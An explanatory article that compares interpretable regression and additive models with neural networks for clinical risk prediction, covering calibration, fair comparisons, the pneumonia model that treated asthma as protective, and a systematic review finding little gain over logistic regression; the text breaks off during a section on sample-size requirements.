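# Simple interpretable models and deep networks in high-stakes clinical prediction

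## How clinical risk models are built and judged

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a condition now or will have some event later. Doctors use these models to decide which patients to test further, monitor or treat. The Framingham score estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease, EuroSCORE II estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery, and PREDICT estimates the chance that a woman with early breast cancer will be alive in five years. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) count more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19 alone, and add that very few models of any kind reach routine practice.

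Most of the older models are regressions, short enough to print on a page. Hospitals can now also use deep networks, which are far larger and can't be read in the same way. Choosing between them raises the questions of when the readable model predicts as well as the network, what doctors and patients gain from being able to read it, and who is responsible when a prediction is wrong.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "high stakes" to describe predictions in medicine and criminal justice that deeply affect people's lives. The ADNEX model, for instance, estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons can use it to choose between a conservative operation and an advanced one. A woman with cancer may get too little surgery if the estimate is too low, and a woman with a benign tumour may have an unnecessary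 major operation if it is too high.

### From a patient to a probability

Logistic regression is the standard readable model. It multiplies each predictor by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The total is the log-odds of the outcome, meaning the natural logarithm of the odds (the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not). A second step converts the log-odds into a probability between 0 and 1:

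log-odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

*Prediction of intracranial findings on CT-scans by alternative modelling techniques* contains a complete model of this kind for predicting the probability that a scan after a head injury will show something wrong inside the skull. As an example, an invented patient is 46 and has fallen, lost consciousness and vomited. The other predictors are absent or at their reference values, so they add nothing.

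| Predictor | This patient | Weight | Adds to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −4.77 |
| Age, per ten years above 16 | 3 decades | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Injured in a fall | yes | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Loss of consciousness | yes | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Vomiting | yes | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| **Total** | | | **−2.23** |

The probability is 1 / (1 + e^2.23), or about 10%. Suppose the doctor then finds a skull fracture, which has a weight of 2.34. The log-odds rise to 0.11 and the probability to 53%. Since e^2.34 is about 10.4, a fracture multiplies the odds by 10.4 for every patient, but the change in probability depends on the patient's starting probability.

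A doctor can check all of this on a pocket calculator and also see what the formula leaves out. It has a weight for coumarins, an older family of blood thinners, but none for newer ones, so a doctor whose patient takes a newer drug knows that the 10% figure doesn't account for it.

Before fitting this model, its builders divided the duration of memory loss after the injury into three bands. In the fitted model, up to two hours adds nothing, two to four hours adds 0.48, and more than four hours adds 2.01. Entering the duration as a number of hours would have forced every extra hour to add the same amount. Predictors that people choose or construct using clinical knowledge are called curated features. Another example is "suicide attempt in the past 90 days", which condenses a long list of dated visits into a yes or a no. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Comparing Machine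 Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* that researchers who use regression have to look for curved effects and interactions themselves, whereas more flexible methods pick them up from the data.

The weights come from past patients. Ordinary fitting chooses the weights under which the outcomes of those patients would have been most probable. With many predictors and few patients, the weights also absorb accidents of that particular sample, which is overfitting, and the model then does worse on anyone new. Penalised logistic regression limits the damage by charging a price for large weights. It maximises

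log-likelihood − λ × (size of the weights)

where the log-likelihood measures fit to the data and λ sets the price. The ridge form measures size by the squares of the weights and shrinks them all. The lasso form uses their absolute values and sets many of them to exactly zero, so it also selects predictors. *Pretreatment risk management of a novel nomogram model* gives an example from liver cancer, where the lasso cut 55 candidate variables to four: tumour size, tumour growth into the portal vein, infection and a blood marker called CA125. The researchers then put those four into an ordinary logistic regression. They chose λ by cross-validation, which means fitting on part of the data, checking on the rest and rotating the parts.

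Hu and colleagues count a regression with a tuned penalty as machine learning, and reserve "statistical" logistic regression for models whose predictors and settings researchers fix in advance. This labeling affects whether machine learning or statistical models seem to perform better in a comparison, but anyone using the finished formula adds up weights either way.

### What a person can read

A deep network also computes weighted sums, but in successive layers. The first layer forms many sums from the raw or lightly processed data and passes each through a simple non-linear function. The results go to the next layer, which repeats the process, until the last layer gives a probability. Training adjusts all the weights together, and there may be millions. The network builds its own features, so nobody has to specify that four hours of memory loss is a turning point. Hu and colleagues write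 that deep networks have a clear advantage on images and free text, but that their advantage on tables of clinical variables remains uncertain. A weight deep inside the network multiplies a quantity with no clinical name, so reading all the weights doesn't explain why a particular patient's predicted risk was 10%.

According to Rudin, a model can be called a black box either because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. Publishing the weights would immediately let people see how a secret regression works, but it would do very little to explain a deep network.

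People can read an interpretable model's calculation directly, so the calculation is itself the explanation. When they cannot read a model, a second method can provide a post-hoc explanation. SHAP, a popular method, divides a prediction among the predictors. In an example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the average risk is 10% and one patient's risk is 15%, and SHAP might attribute +2 points to age, +4 to blood pressure and −1 to current medication. These contributions add up correctly, but they don't show how the network combined the predictors, and they describe associations in the model, which need not be causes of disease. Rudin also objects that an explanation faithful in every case would make the original model unnecessary, so any explanation must be wrong in some cases. Whether imperfect explanations still help clinicians has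 to be tested by experiment.

Regression models are not always readable either. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, proposes a strict test in which a person should be able to take the inputs and weights and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. The head-injury model passes, but a regression with several hundred predictors fails, and Lipton notes that a compact neural network could be more transparent than such a regression. A looser test requires only that each part make sense separately. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to linear models and to generalized additive models, which fit one curve per predictor.

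Correlated predictors make weights hard to interpret even under the looser test, because each weight describes the effect of its predictor with all the others held fixed. In Lipton's example, the weight of flu vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Readers should therefore be cautious about drawing conclusions from the sign of one weight in a model with hundreds of overlapping diagnosis codes.

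### Measuring the predictions

The most common measure of performance is the AUC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Suppose a model gives risks of 60% and 20% to two patients who later have a heart attack, and 30%, 10% and 5% to three who don't. Pairing each patient in the first group with each in the second makes six pairs. The model ranks five of them correctly, missing only the pair of 20% and 30%, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

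The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so halving all five leaves it at 0.83. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the ADNEX model, whose probabilities could all be divided by 100 without changing the AUC, even though a woman at extreme risk would then look safe.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates, which the AUC does not measure. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients given a risk of 20% go on to have the event. In the sample of 894 women that Van Calster and colleagues analysed, ADNEX had an excellent AUC of 0.91, but its predicted risks added up to only about 353 cancers, while 434 women had cancer.

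Two models can rank patients equally well and still lead to very different numbers of people being treated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a test of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on two million patients. The AUCs were nearly the same, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham model. But Framingham overestimated risk, so at the usual treatment threshold of 20% it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2. Anyone choosing by AUC would have picked Framingham, which would have led to treatment for nearly twice as many men.

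Once a threshold is set, the positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. Surgeons often use ADNEX with a threshold of 10%, which amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer properly treated. At that threshold it flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer, so the positive predictive value was 72%. But almost half the women in that sample had cancer. If the model flagged the same shares of women with and without cancer in a group of 10,000 of whom only 100 had cancer, it would flag about 95 women with cancer and 3,530 without, and the positive predictive value would fall below 3%. The same arithmetic applies to any model that predicts rare events such as suicide.

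All these figures depend on which patients are used to calculate them. Internal validation tests a model on the population it was built from, for example by cross-validation. External validation tests it on patients from another place or period, where it usually performs worse. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues give the example of a logistic regression for coronary artery disease, built on 5,677 patients at 18 centres in Europe and America. Among patients in Innsbruck it overestimated risk, and its predictions were too extreme at both ends. Simple models, too, can therefore be poorly calibrated in a new population. Users can often correct the calibration by refitting the whole model on local patients, or by using those patients to adjust only its constant and the overall spread of its predictions. The more limited adjustment does not change how the model ranks patients, so the AUC stays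 the same.

### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison of a deep network with logistic regression means little unless both models predict the same outcome for the same patients and have access to the same information. If the network receives the doctors' notes and the regression receives ten laboratory values, a difference in AUC may come from the notes. The regression may need the information in the notes as curated features, and building them is a legitimate part of the method.

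The information a model uses must also have been available before the outcome. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* deliberately demonstrates what happens otherwise. The researchers left in a variable for the site of the pain, which was recorded as "no pain" for every child without pain, and the AUC was exactly 1.000, compared with a defensible figure of about 0.96.

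Both models also need proper tuning, and published comparisons often neglect the simple one. *Stronger Baseline Models* (Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a paper that used a neural network to predict death from covid-19, which occurred in under 2% of cases. The network had an AUC of around 0.7, and the original comparison models had not been adjusted for the rarity of deaths. When Wolfrath and colleagues gave deaths more weight in the fitting, a logistic regression reached about 0.83. That is a strong result for ranking, but the study of children's leg pain attributes overly extreme predicted risks to this kind of weighting.

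Both models must be tested on patients whose data were not used to build them. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), the reporting standard for this field, specifies that test patients must not overlap with those used for training, tuning or choosing between models. Without this separation, a model can look better than it is. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues fitted a model of death after injury to samples of different sizes, with ten of its fourteen predictors being random noise. The AUC in the full data was 0.815. In small samples, when the model was tested on the same patients it was fitted to, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

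Testing a model on patients from other sites is an even harder test. Wolfrath and colleagues rebuilt a published transformer, a type of deep network, that predicted heart disease using data from 303 patients in Cleveland. It was right for 90% of test patients, compared with 87% for logistic regression. If they kept the original split, which left about 30 patients for testing, that is a difference of one patient. On patients from other sites, the regression did better, with an AUC of 0.80 compared with 0.77 for the transformer.

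Small tests can also make different models look the same. In *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery*, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.881 and the best machine-learning model 0.885. With 78 patients, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.031 or more, and the paper rightly does not conclude that the models are equal.

To show that two models perform equally well, a study must fix a margin in advance and have enough data to establish that the difference falls within it. Ebrahim (2026) did this in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, which used simulated patients with known true risks to compare a penalised logistic regression with three large networks pre-trained on artificial tables. One of the networks, TabPFN-3.5, had an error in predicted risk equivalent to the regression's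 in 44 of the 48 main scenarios and smaller in the other four, which all had just 200 patients and a rare outcome. However, the margin was so generous that in 12 of the 48 scenarios even a perfect model counted as no better than equivalent.

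## The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

All of these tests compare a model's predictions with what happened to past patients who were being treated by doctors. A model can do well on such tests and still be dangerous if hospitals use its predictions to change treatment. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s pneumonia project at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University.

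### The project and the asthma rule

The project aimed to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, since home treatment was far cheaper than hospital care and usually more comfortable. A model would predict each patient's risk of death, and doctors would admit only those at high risk. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues wrote in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995) that the ideal model would need only a few findings and be simple enough for a doctor to work out on paper.

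The main dataset covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. Clinical experts chose 46 variables, including asthma. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer and about 600 weights. The network was much smaller than a modern deep network but already too complex to interpret.

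A third method learned if-then rules. One rule put patients under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 in the low-risk group. Ambrosino and colleagues could make the rule learner more cautious by raising the penalty for deaths among patients it classified as low-risk. At one setting, it classified 1,521 of the test patients as low-risk, and 15 of them died, which met the clinicians' target of about 1%.

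Caruana (2017) reports in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the rule learner produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern in the data was probably real. People with asthma probably noticed breathing trouble sooner and got help earlier, and hospitals probably admitted most of them immediately, some to intensive care.

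Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the neural networks were the most accurate models, but the team judged them too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. The regression also treated asthma as protective, but anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it. The team assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew ways to fix it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. They worried more that the networks might contain similar errors nobody had found. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might rate them as low-risk without anyone noticing.

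The project's 1995 and 1997 papers don't mention the asthma rule, so the story rests on Caruana's later accounts. The doctors' explanation was also an informed guess, which the team had no data to test.

### How treatment can reverse an association

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors treat asthmatic patients sooner and more intensively. The treatment works so well that these patients die less often than other pneumonia patients. A model given patients' asthma status and outcomes, but not their treatment, therefore gives asthma a negative weight.

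The invented figures below show the reversal in 2,000 patients. In this example, the patients who receive the two kinds of care are equally ill apart from asthma.

| Patients | Care | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Intensive | 900 | 54 | 6% |
| With asthma | Ordinary | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| **With asthma** | **All** | **1,000** | **74** | **7.4%** |
| Without asthma | Intensive | 200 | 8 | 4% |
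| Without asthma | Ordinary | 800 | 96 | 12% |
| **Without asthma** | **All** | **1,000** | **104** | **10.4%** |

Patients with asthma die more often than other patients who get the same kind of care, whether intensive or ordinary. But they die less often overall, because 90% of them get intensive care, compared with 20% of other patients. A logistic regression with asthma as its only predictor would give it a weight of −0.37. If a hospital relied on that weight and gave all the patients with asthma ordinary care, deaths among them would rise from 74 to 200.

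Doctors need to predict each patient's risk both at home and in hospital before they choose the treatment, so adding the treatment as an ordinary predictor doesn't solve the problem. The two predictions require data on similar patients who received each kind of care, but the 14,199 patients had all been in hospital. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues therefore explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Asthmatic patients are a likely exception. The researchers ruled out assigning patients to home or hospital at random because some severely ill people would have been treated at home.

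A second dataset, covering 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, did include people whom doctors had treated at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used it to predict a "dire outcome", meaning death within 30 days, a severe complication or certain emergencies requiring intensive care. Doctors following the paper's best neural network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, five of whom had a dire outcome. Doctors actually sent home 280, also with five dire outcomes. The paper estimates that the reduction in admissions would save about $1.5 billion a year across American emergency departments.

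But 132 of those 394 patients had been in hospital, and the estimate assumes they would have done equally well at home. Cooper and colleagues argue that this assumption is more plausible for patients at very low predicted risk. The asthma case weakens that argument, because good hospital care may be why a patient's predicted risk is so low.

### How much accuracy the team gave up

Caruana and colleagues report that the neural networks' AUC on the 14,199 inpatients was about 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression. The 1997 comparison used a different measure, the share of patients predicted to survive who died. No method differed significantly from logistic regression on this measure, and all eight methods had error rates within one percentage point of each other. The 1997 researchers calculated that a study would need about 450,000 patients, on average, to establish differences as small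 as the ones they saw.

The gap was much wider on the 2,287 patients, at 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for the regression, but this regression was weak. It had 102 predictors and 1,601 training patients, of whom about 184 would have had a dire outcome if the rate was the same as in the test set. That is fewer than two outcomes per predictor, and the researchers chose the predictors by significance tests rather than shrinking the weights with a penalty. The regression had reached 0.829 with 800 training patients, so doubling the data made it worse. Cooper and colleagues suggest that their method of selecting variables may have been the cause.

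The winning network was an average of ten networks. The researchers had trained it to predict related facts such as length of stay and hospital cost, which helped it learn about severity. Much simpler methods came close to its score of 0.863. The rule learner reached 0.851, and simple Bayes, which treats each finding as a separate piece of evidence and adds them up, reached 0.854. Neither was significantly worse than the network. A team that wanted a readable model for these patients could therefore have chosen one of these and lost about 0.01 rather than 0.09.

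### Curves in place of straight lines

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 inpatients with a generalized additive model, which has one curve per predictor. They added terms for pairs of predictors:

log-odds = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Each of f₁, f₂ and so on is a curve that converts one predictor's value into points added to the log-odds. A term such as f₁₂ does the same for two predictors together, and a reader can view it as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

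The curves come from boosting, a method that builds a model out of many small corrections. The program starts with one predictor, say age, and fits a shallow decision tree, which splits patients at one or two ages and gives each group a number. It adds that correction to the model, moves to the next predictor and fits a tree to the errors that remain. It cycles through all the predictors many times. Adding up all the trees for age gives the age curve, a series of small steps. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) describes this procedure under its current name, the explainable boosting machine.

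Caruana and colleagues then looked for pairs of features that explained some of the remaining error. They used cross-validation to decide how many pairs to keep, and kept ten of the 1,035 possible, which brought the model to 56 terms. They repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples of the patients, averaged the results, and used the spread between resamples to put error bars on each curve.

When a model includes terms for pairs of predictors, part of the effect of age can be assigned to either the age curve or a term for age and cancer without changing any prediction. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) describes a step called purification, which moves all single-predictor effects into the single-predictor curves. Without it, a doctor reading the age curve might see only part of the effect of age.

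A doctor reads a curve by finding the patient's value on the horizontal axis and reading off the points it adds to the log-odds. In the pneumonia model, age contributes about −0.27 below 50, passes zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If the baseline risk is 10%, a log-odds of −2.20, and all other terms are zero, a 40-year-old has a risk of 7.8% and an 86-year-old 13.6%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise the older patient's risk to about 30% or more. The heat map for age and cancer shows why pairs of variables can matter, since the youngest patients have the highest risk among those with cancer, while risk rises with age among the others.

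Caruana and colleagues also tested the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They had 195,901 patients for training, 100,823 for testing and 3,956 predictors. The AUCs were as follows:

| Model | Pneumonia death | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many averaged trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
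| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model with pairs did best on pneumonia and practically tied with boosted trees on readmission. Only about 450 of the pneumonia test patients died, so the small differences in that column are uncertain. The gain of 0.03 over logistic regression on readmission was measured on a far larger test set. Neither column includes a neural network, although Caruana later wrote that the new pneumonia model was as accurate as the best networks of the 1990s.

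Most of the additive model's gain over regression comes from its single-feature curves. The regression used expert-defined ranges, such as ages 40 to 54. When the researchers gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC on pneumonia fell by about 0.01.

The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, too many for a person to work through, so it fails Lipton's strict test. The researchers instead listed the largest terms for individual patients. One patient's predicted risk was 93%, and the six largest terms all concerned drugs, most of them for cancer or the side effects of its treatment. Together, these terms multiplied the predicted odds of readmission by about 4.7. Unlike SHAP scores, they are the numbers the model adds up. For another patient, the four largest terms were counts of inpatient visits over different periods. These counts overlap so much that how the model divides points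 among them means little.

### Editing a term

The new pneumonia model again gave asthma a negative score. Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to fix this, either setting the term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Neither changes the other terms. The program also centres each term to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower predictions overall.

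*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors make such changes on screen. In the pneumonia model, a user can replace a sudden jump in risk between ages 81 and 87 with a gradual rise. A physician on the team also edited a model of sepsis in children, in which predicted risk dipped at temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that the dip reflected how doctors treat fever, and flattened it so that the model would not underestimate those children's risk. GAM Changer recalculates the model's performance after each edit, for all patients and for subgroups, and keeps a dated history in which users can record their reasons.

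However, the performance figures are a poor guide to an edit like the asthma one. Asthma patients in the test data received the same special care as those in the training data, so correcting the asthma term will tend to make the model look less accurate. The data also don't show how large the corrected weight should be. In the invented table, the right weight under ordinary care is +0.61, but calculating it requires knowing which care each patient received. With the real data, doctors have to supply the number from their own knowledge.

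Early admission may not fully explain the low death rate among asthmatic patients, and that explanation could be wrong. Other studies have also found lower death rates in people with asthma. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of covid-19 patients in Spain, found that the odds of death in hospital were 27% lower for people with asthma. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* found that 21.6% of patients with stable asthma and severe sepsis died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. Everyone in that study was critically ill, so access to intensive care can't by itself explain the gap. Asthmatic patients may have arrived earlier or been less sick on arrival, or the difference may have some other cause. When deciding whom to send home, it still seems safer to treat asthma as dangerous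 until there is evidence about asthmatic patients who stayed at home.

### What deleting a variable does

Asthmatic patients in the data really did die less often, so the asthma pattern is different from a shortcut in an image model, which has nothing to do with the patient's condition. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths and costs should keep the negative weight, because it makes the forecast more accurate. That holds as long as hospitals keep treating asthmatic patients the same way. Doctors deciding whom to send home would be changing that treatment, so they can't use the same weight.

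If asthma is deleted from the data and the model is fitted again, other variables can take over its effect. Suppose that in the invented example 60% of patients with asthma wheeze and 10% of the others do, and that wheezing itself has no effect on survival. Without asthma in the model, wheezing looks protective, with a death rate of 7.8% among patients who wheeze and 9.5% among those who don't. The actual pneumonia data include variables for wheezing and chronic lung disease. Caruana therefore recommends keeping asthma in the data when fitting the model, then editing its term. The related terms may still include some of the effect of treatment, so an editor has to check those too.

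### Errors that readers miss

Caruana and colleagues found in the other curves that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana later added heart disease. They suspect the cause is again earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s team had missed these patterns because the rule learner happened not to produce rules about them. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same patients and found that the odds of death were more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain, 20% lower with asthma and 18% lower with chronic lung disease.

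Other oddities had different causes. Predicted risk fell above the age of 100, which the researchers attributed to overfitting because the data included very few people that old. The heart-rate curve was uninformative between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the database recorded every value in that range as zero, the code it also used for missing measurements. Readers needed to know the data to avoid mistaking these curves for medical facts.

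Readers also overlook patterns in the curves. The 2015 paper printed a curve for creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, but did not discuss it. Ten years later, Lengerich and colleagues reported that in these patients a creatinine level above 5 mg/dL was associated with a lower risk of death, although it indicates advanced kidney failure. Recent intensive-care records from another hospital showed a similar pattern, in which risk was highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell above that. Those records included treatments, and doctors used continuous dialysis much more often at the higher levels. This is better evidence that treatment explains the lower risk than anyone has produced for asthma.

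Lengerich and colleagues wrote tests that check every curve for sudden jumps and for places where risk peaks and then falls, so that readers don't have to spot them by eye. These tests can flag creatinine. Asthma, however, is either present or absent, so its term has no curve to check, and someone still has to look at the sign and recognize that it is wrong.

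## The review of 71 studies that found no gain over logistic regression

The pneumonia researchers lost about 0.02 of AUC on their main dataset by choosing logistic regression over a neural network, but the loss could differ for other diseases. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) collected comparisons from across medicine in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*. Logistic regression and machine learning had the same AUC on average when the comparison was fair.

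### How the reviewers chose and graded the studies

Christodoulou and colleagues searched Medline, an index of medical journals, for articles published between January 2016 and August 2017. Of the 927 articles they found, they kept 71 that compared logistic regression with machine learning for predicting a yes-or-no outcome in individual patients. They excluded studies that made predictions from images, signals or very large numbers of measurements per patient, as well as papers that introduced a new method, since the developers of a method may favor it.

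The median study had 1,250 patients, 19 candidate predictors and 8 events per predictor. An event is a patient with the less common outcome, such as one who died in a study where most survived. The most common machine-learning methods were single decision trees, random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. Support vector machines separate two groups of patients with a boundary that can be curved. The reviewers counted penalised regression as logistic regression. They counted generalized additive models as neither logistic regression nor machine learning, so the review provides no evidence about the kind of model that Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia.

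Fifty-eight of the studies reported usable AUCs for both logistic regression and machine learning. Many tried several methods or predicted several outcomes, so they yielded 282 comparisons. The reviewers checked each comparison for five problems.

| Problem | Comparisons where it was present or unclear |
|---|---|
| Biased or unclear validation | 119 |
| Continuous predictors cut into categories for one model only | 44 |
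| Predictors pre-selected from the data for one model only | 39 |
| Different candidate predictors for the two models | 14 |
| Correction for rare outcomes in one model only | 5 |

A comparison counted as having a low risk of bias only if it was clearly free of all five problems, and 145 comparisons met that standard. Many of the validation problems concerned tuning. In 27 studies the reviewers couldn't tell which patients the researchers had used to choose a method's settings, and in five the researchers had used the test patients to improve the model. Ordinary logistic regression has no such settings, so tuning on the test patients favours the more flexible method.

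Some of the reporting was contradictory. One paper reported an AUC of 0.52 for a regression model, but also reported that the model correctly identified 84% of the patients with the outcome and 87% of those without it. A model with those rates must have an AUC of at least 0.73.

### The results and the objections

The AUC can't go above 1, so the reviewers compared models on a stretched scale, ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)). The last column below converts their averages back into AUCs, assuming logistic regression scores 0.80.

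| Comparisons | Number | Average advantage of machine learning on the stretched scale (95% interval) | Machine learning's AUC if regression has 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.83) |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.86) |
| All | 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.84 (0.82 to 0.85) |

The low-risk average is zero, but its interval runs from a loss of about 0.03 to a gain of about 0.03, which includes the pneumonia networks' advantage of 0.02. So despite its title, the review doesn't rule out a small average benefit. It also can't show that the five problems caused the whole difference between the low-risk and high-risk groups, which may have differed in other ways. The reviewers didn't analyse the effects of sample size, number of predictors or tuning, and they list this as a limitation.

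The review provides very little evidence about deep networks. Of the 26 studies that used a neural network, 22 used one with a single hidden layer, and only three clearly used more. The review also excluded images and signals, the data on which deep networks do best. It therefore covers mostly older methods applied to tables of clinical variables.

The typical study was small, but this matters less than it might seem, because four of the studies that passed all five checks had between 99,000 and 378,000 patients, and the analysis gave more weight to comparisons with more test patients. However, those four studies had only 28 to 35 predictors each. Some researchers argue that machine learning has an advantage when there are hundreds of predictors, and the review has no good evidence on that. The seven studies with more than 100 predictors supplied 23 comparisons, all at high risk of bias,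 with a median AUC difference of −0.005, slightly favoring regression.

The review's averages also mix strong methods with weak ones. Single decision trees did worse than all the other machine-learning methods, so the others probably did slightly better than logistic regression on average in the low-risk comparisons. The regressions were often crude, however, and better ones might have scored higher. Only seven of the 71 studies looked for curved effects, and only eight mentioned interactions, where the effect of one predictor depends on another.

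Hu and colleagues object that the review compares only AUCs. Christodoulou and colleagues had little choice, because 56 of the 71 studies didn't discuss calibration and only one assessed whether using the model would lead to better decisions.

### Why a table of clinical variables leaves little to gain

Christodoulou and colleagues suggest that noise is part of the explanation. Flexible methods do well at tasks such as recognising handwriting, where nearly every image has one right answer. But two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a true risk of 10% and the other half 30%. A model that gave every patient the correct risk would have an AUC of only 0.66, because most high-risk patients would not have the event and some low-risk patients would. No network could beat that score with the same information, and a regression that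 separated the two groups would match it.

The shape of the effects also matters, because logistic regression adds up separate contributions and a flexible method can beat it only where effects curve or depend on each other. According to Hu and colleagues, clinical tables usually hold a small set of meaningful predictors with roughly linear effects and few interactions. There are exceptions, such as the interaction between age and cancer in the pneumonia data.

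Doctors have also identified many of the useful predictors before anyone fits a model. In *Logistic regression has similar performance to optimised machine learning algorithms*, Lynam, Dennis and colleagues (2020) used seven predictors to distinguish type 1 from type 2 diabetes in adults: age at diagnosis, body mass index, sex, three blood fats and a test for antibodies associated with type 1. The two types are hard to tell apart in adults, and mistakes are dangerous because people with type 1 need insulin to survive. The team trained seven kinds of model on 960 patients from Exeter and tested them on 504 from another region.

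Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.95 on the new patients, and the six machine-learning methods had between 0.92 and 0.94. The regression's predictions correlated at 0.99 with those of a small neural network, so the two models had learned nearly the same thing, though the network was slightly better calibrated. The antibody test came out of decades of diabetes research, and its yes-or-no result leaves little more for a model to learn. The study may also make the task look easier than it is, since the researchers had to exclude patients whose diabetes type they couldn't establish, most of whom had developed diabetes too recently.

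### How many events flexible methods need

Flexible methods overfit more easily than regression, so they need more data. Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) measured how much more in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, using a simulation based on patients with head and neck cancer, severe brain injury or minor head injury.

They first copied each group's records until each group had between 17,000 and 26,000. Then they fitted one method, such as a random forest, to all of a group's records, treated its predicted risks as the truth, and drew new outcomes at random from those risks. Finally, they fitted five methods to samples of increasing size and tested them on held-back records. They repeated this using each method in turn to generate the outcomes, so that the same method was not favored every time.

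The researchers measured optimism, the AUC on the training patients minus the AUC on new ones. It generally fell below 0.01 for logistic regression at 20 to 50 events per predictor, but was often still above 0.01 for random forests, support vector machines and neural networks with more than 200 events per predictor.

The median study in the 2019 review had 19 predictors, and the median event rate was 18%. At that rate, a model with 19 predictors needs about 2,100 patients to have 20 events per predictor, and about 21,000 to have 200. The median study had 1,250 patients, too few even for a regression. Hu and colleagues cite a later review in which 73% of logistic regression models had fewer patients than the recommended minimum.

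A model with high optimism can still predict well. In the simulation, forests did about as well as regression on new patients, and better when the true relationship between predictors and outcome was complex and data were plentiful. In the cancer group, with about 6,000 events for training, regression had an AUC of 0.797 and the forest 0.784 when a regression model had generated the outcomes. When a forest had generated them, the forest had an AUC of 0.929 and regression 0.880.

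Silvey and Liu (2024), in *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, repeated the exercise on 16 datasets with between 70,000 and a million patients. For each method, they found the sample size at which its AUC came within 0.02 of its AUC on the full dataset. XGBoost, a program that builds boosted trees, was best or tied for best on 14 of the 16 full datasets.

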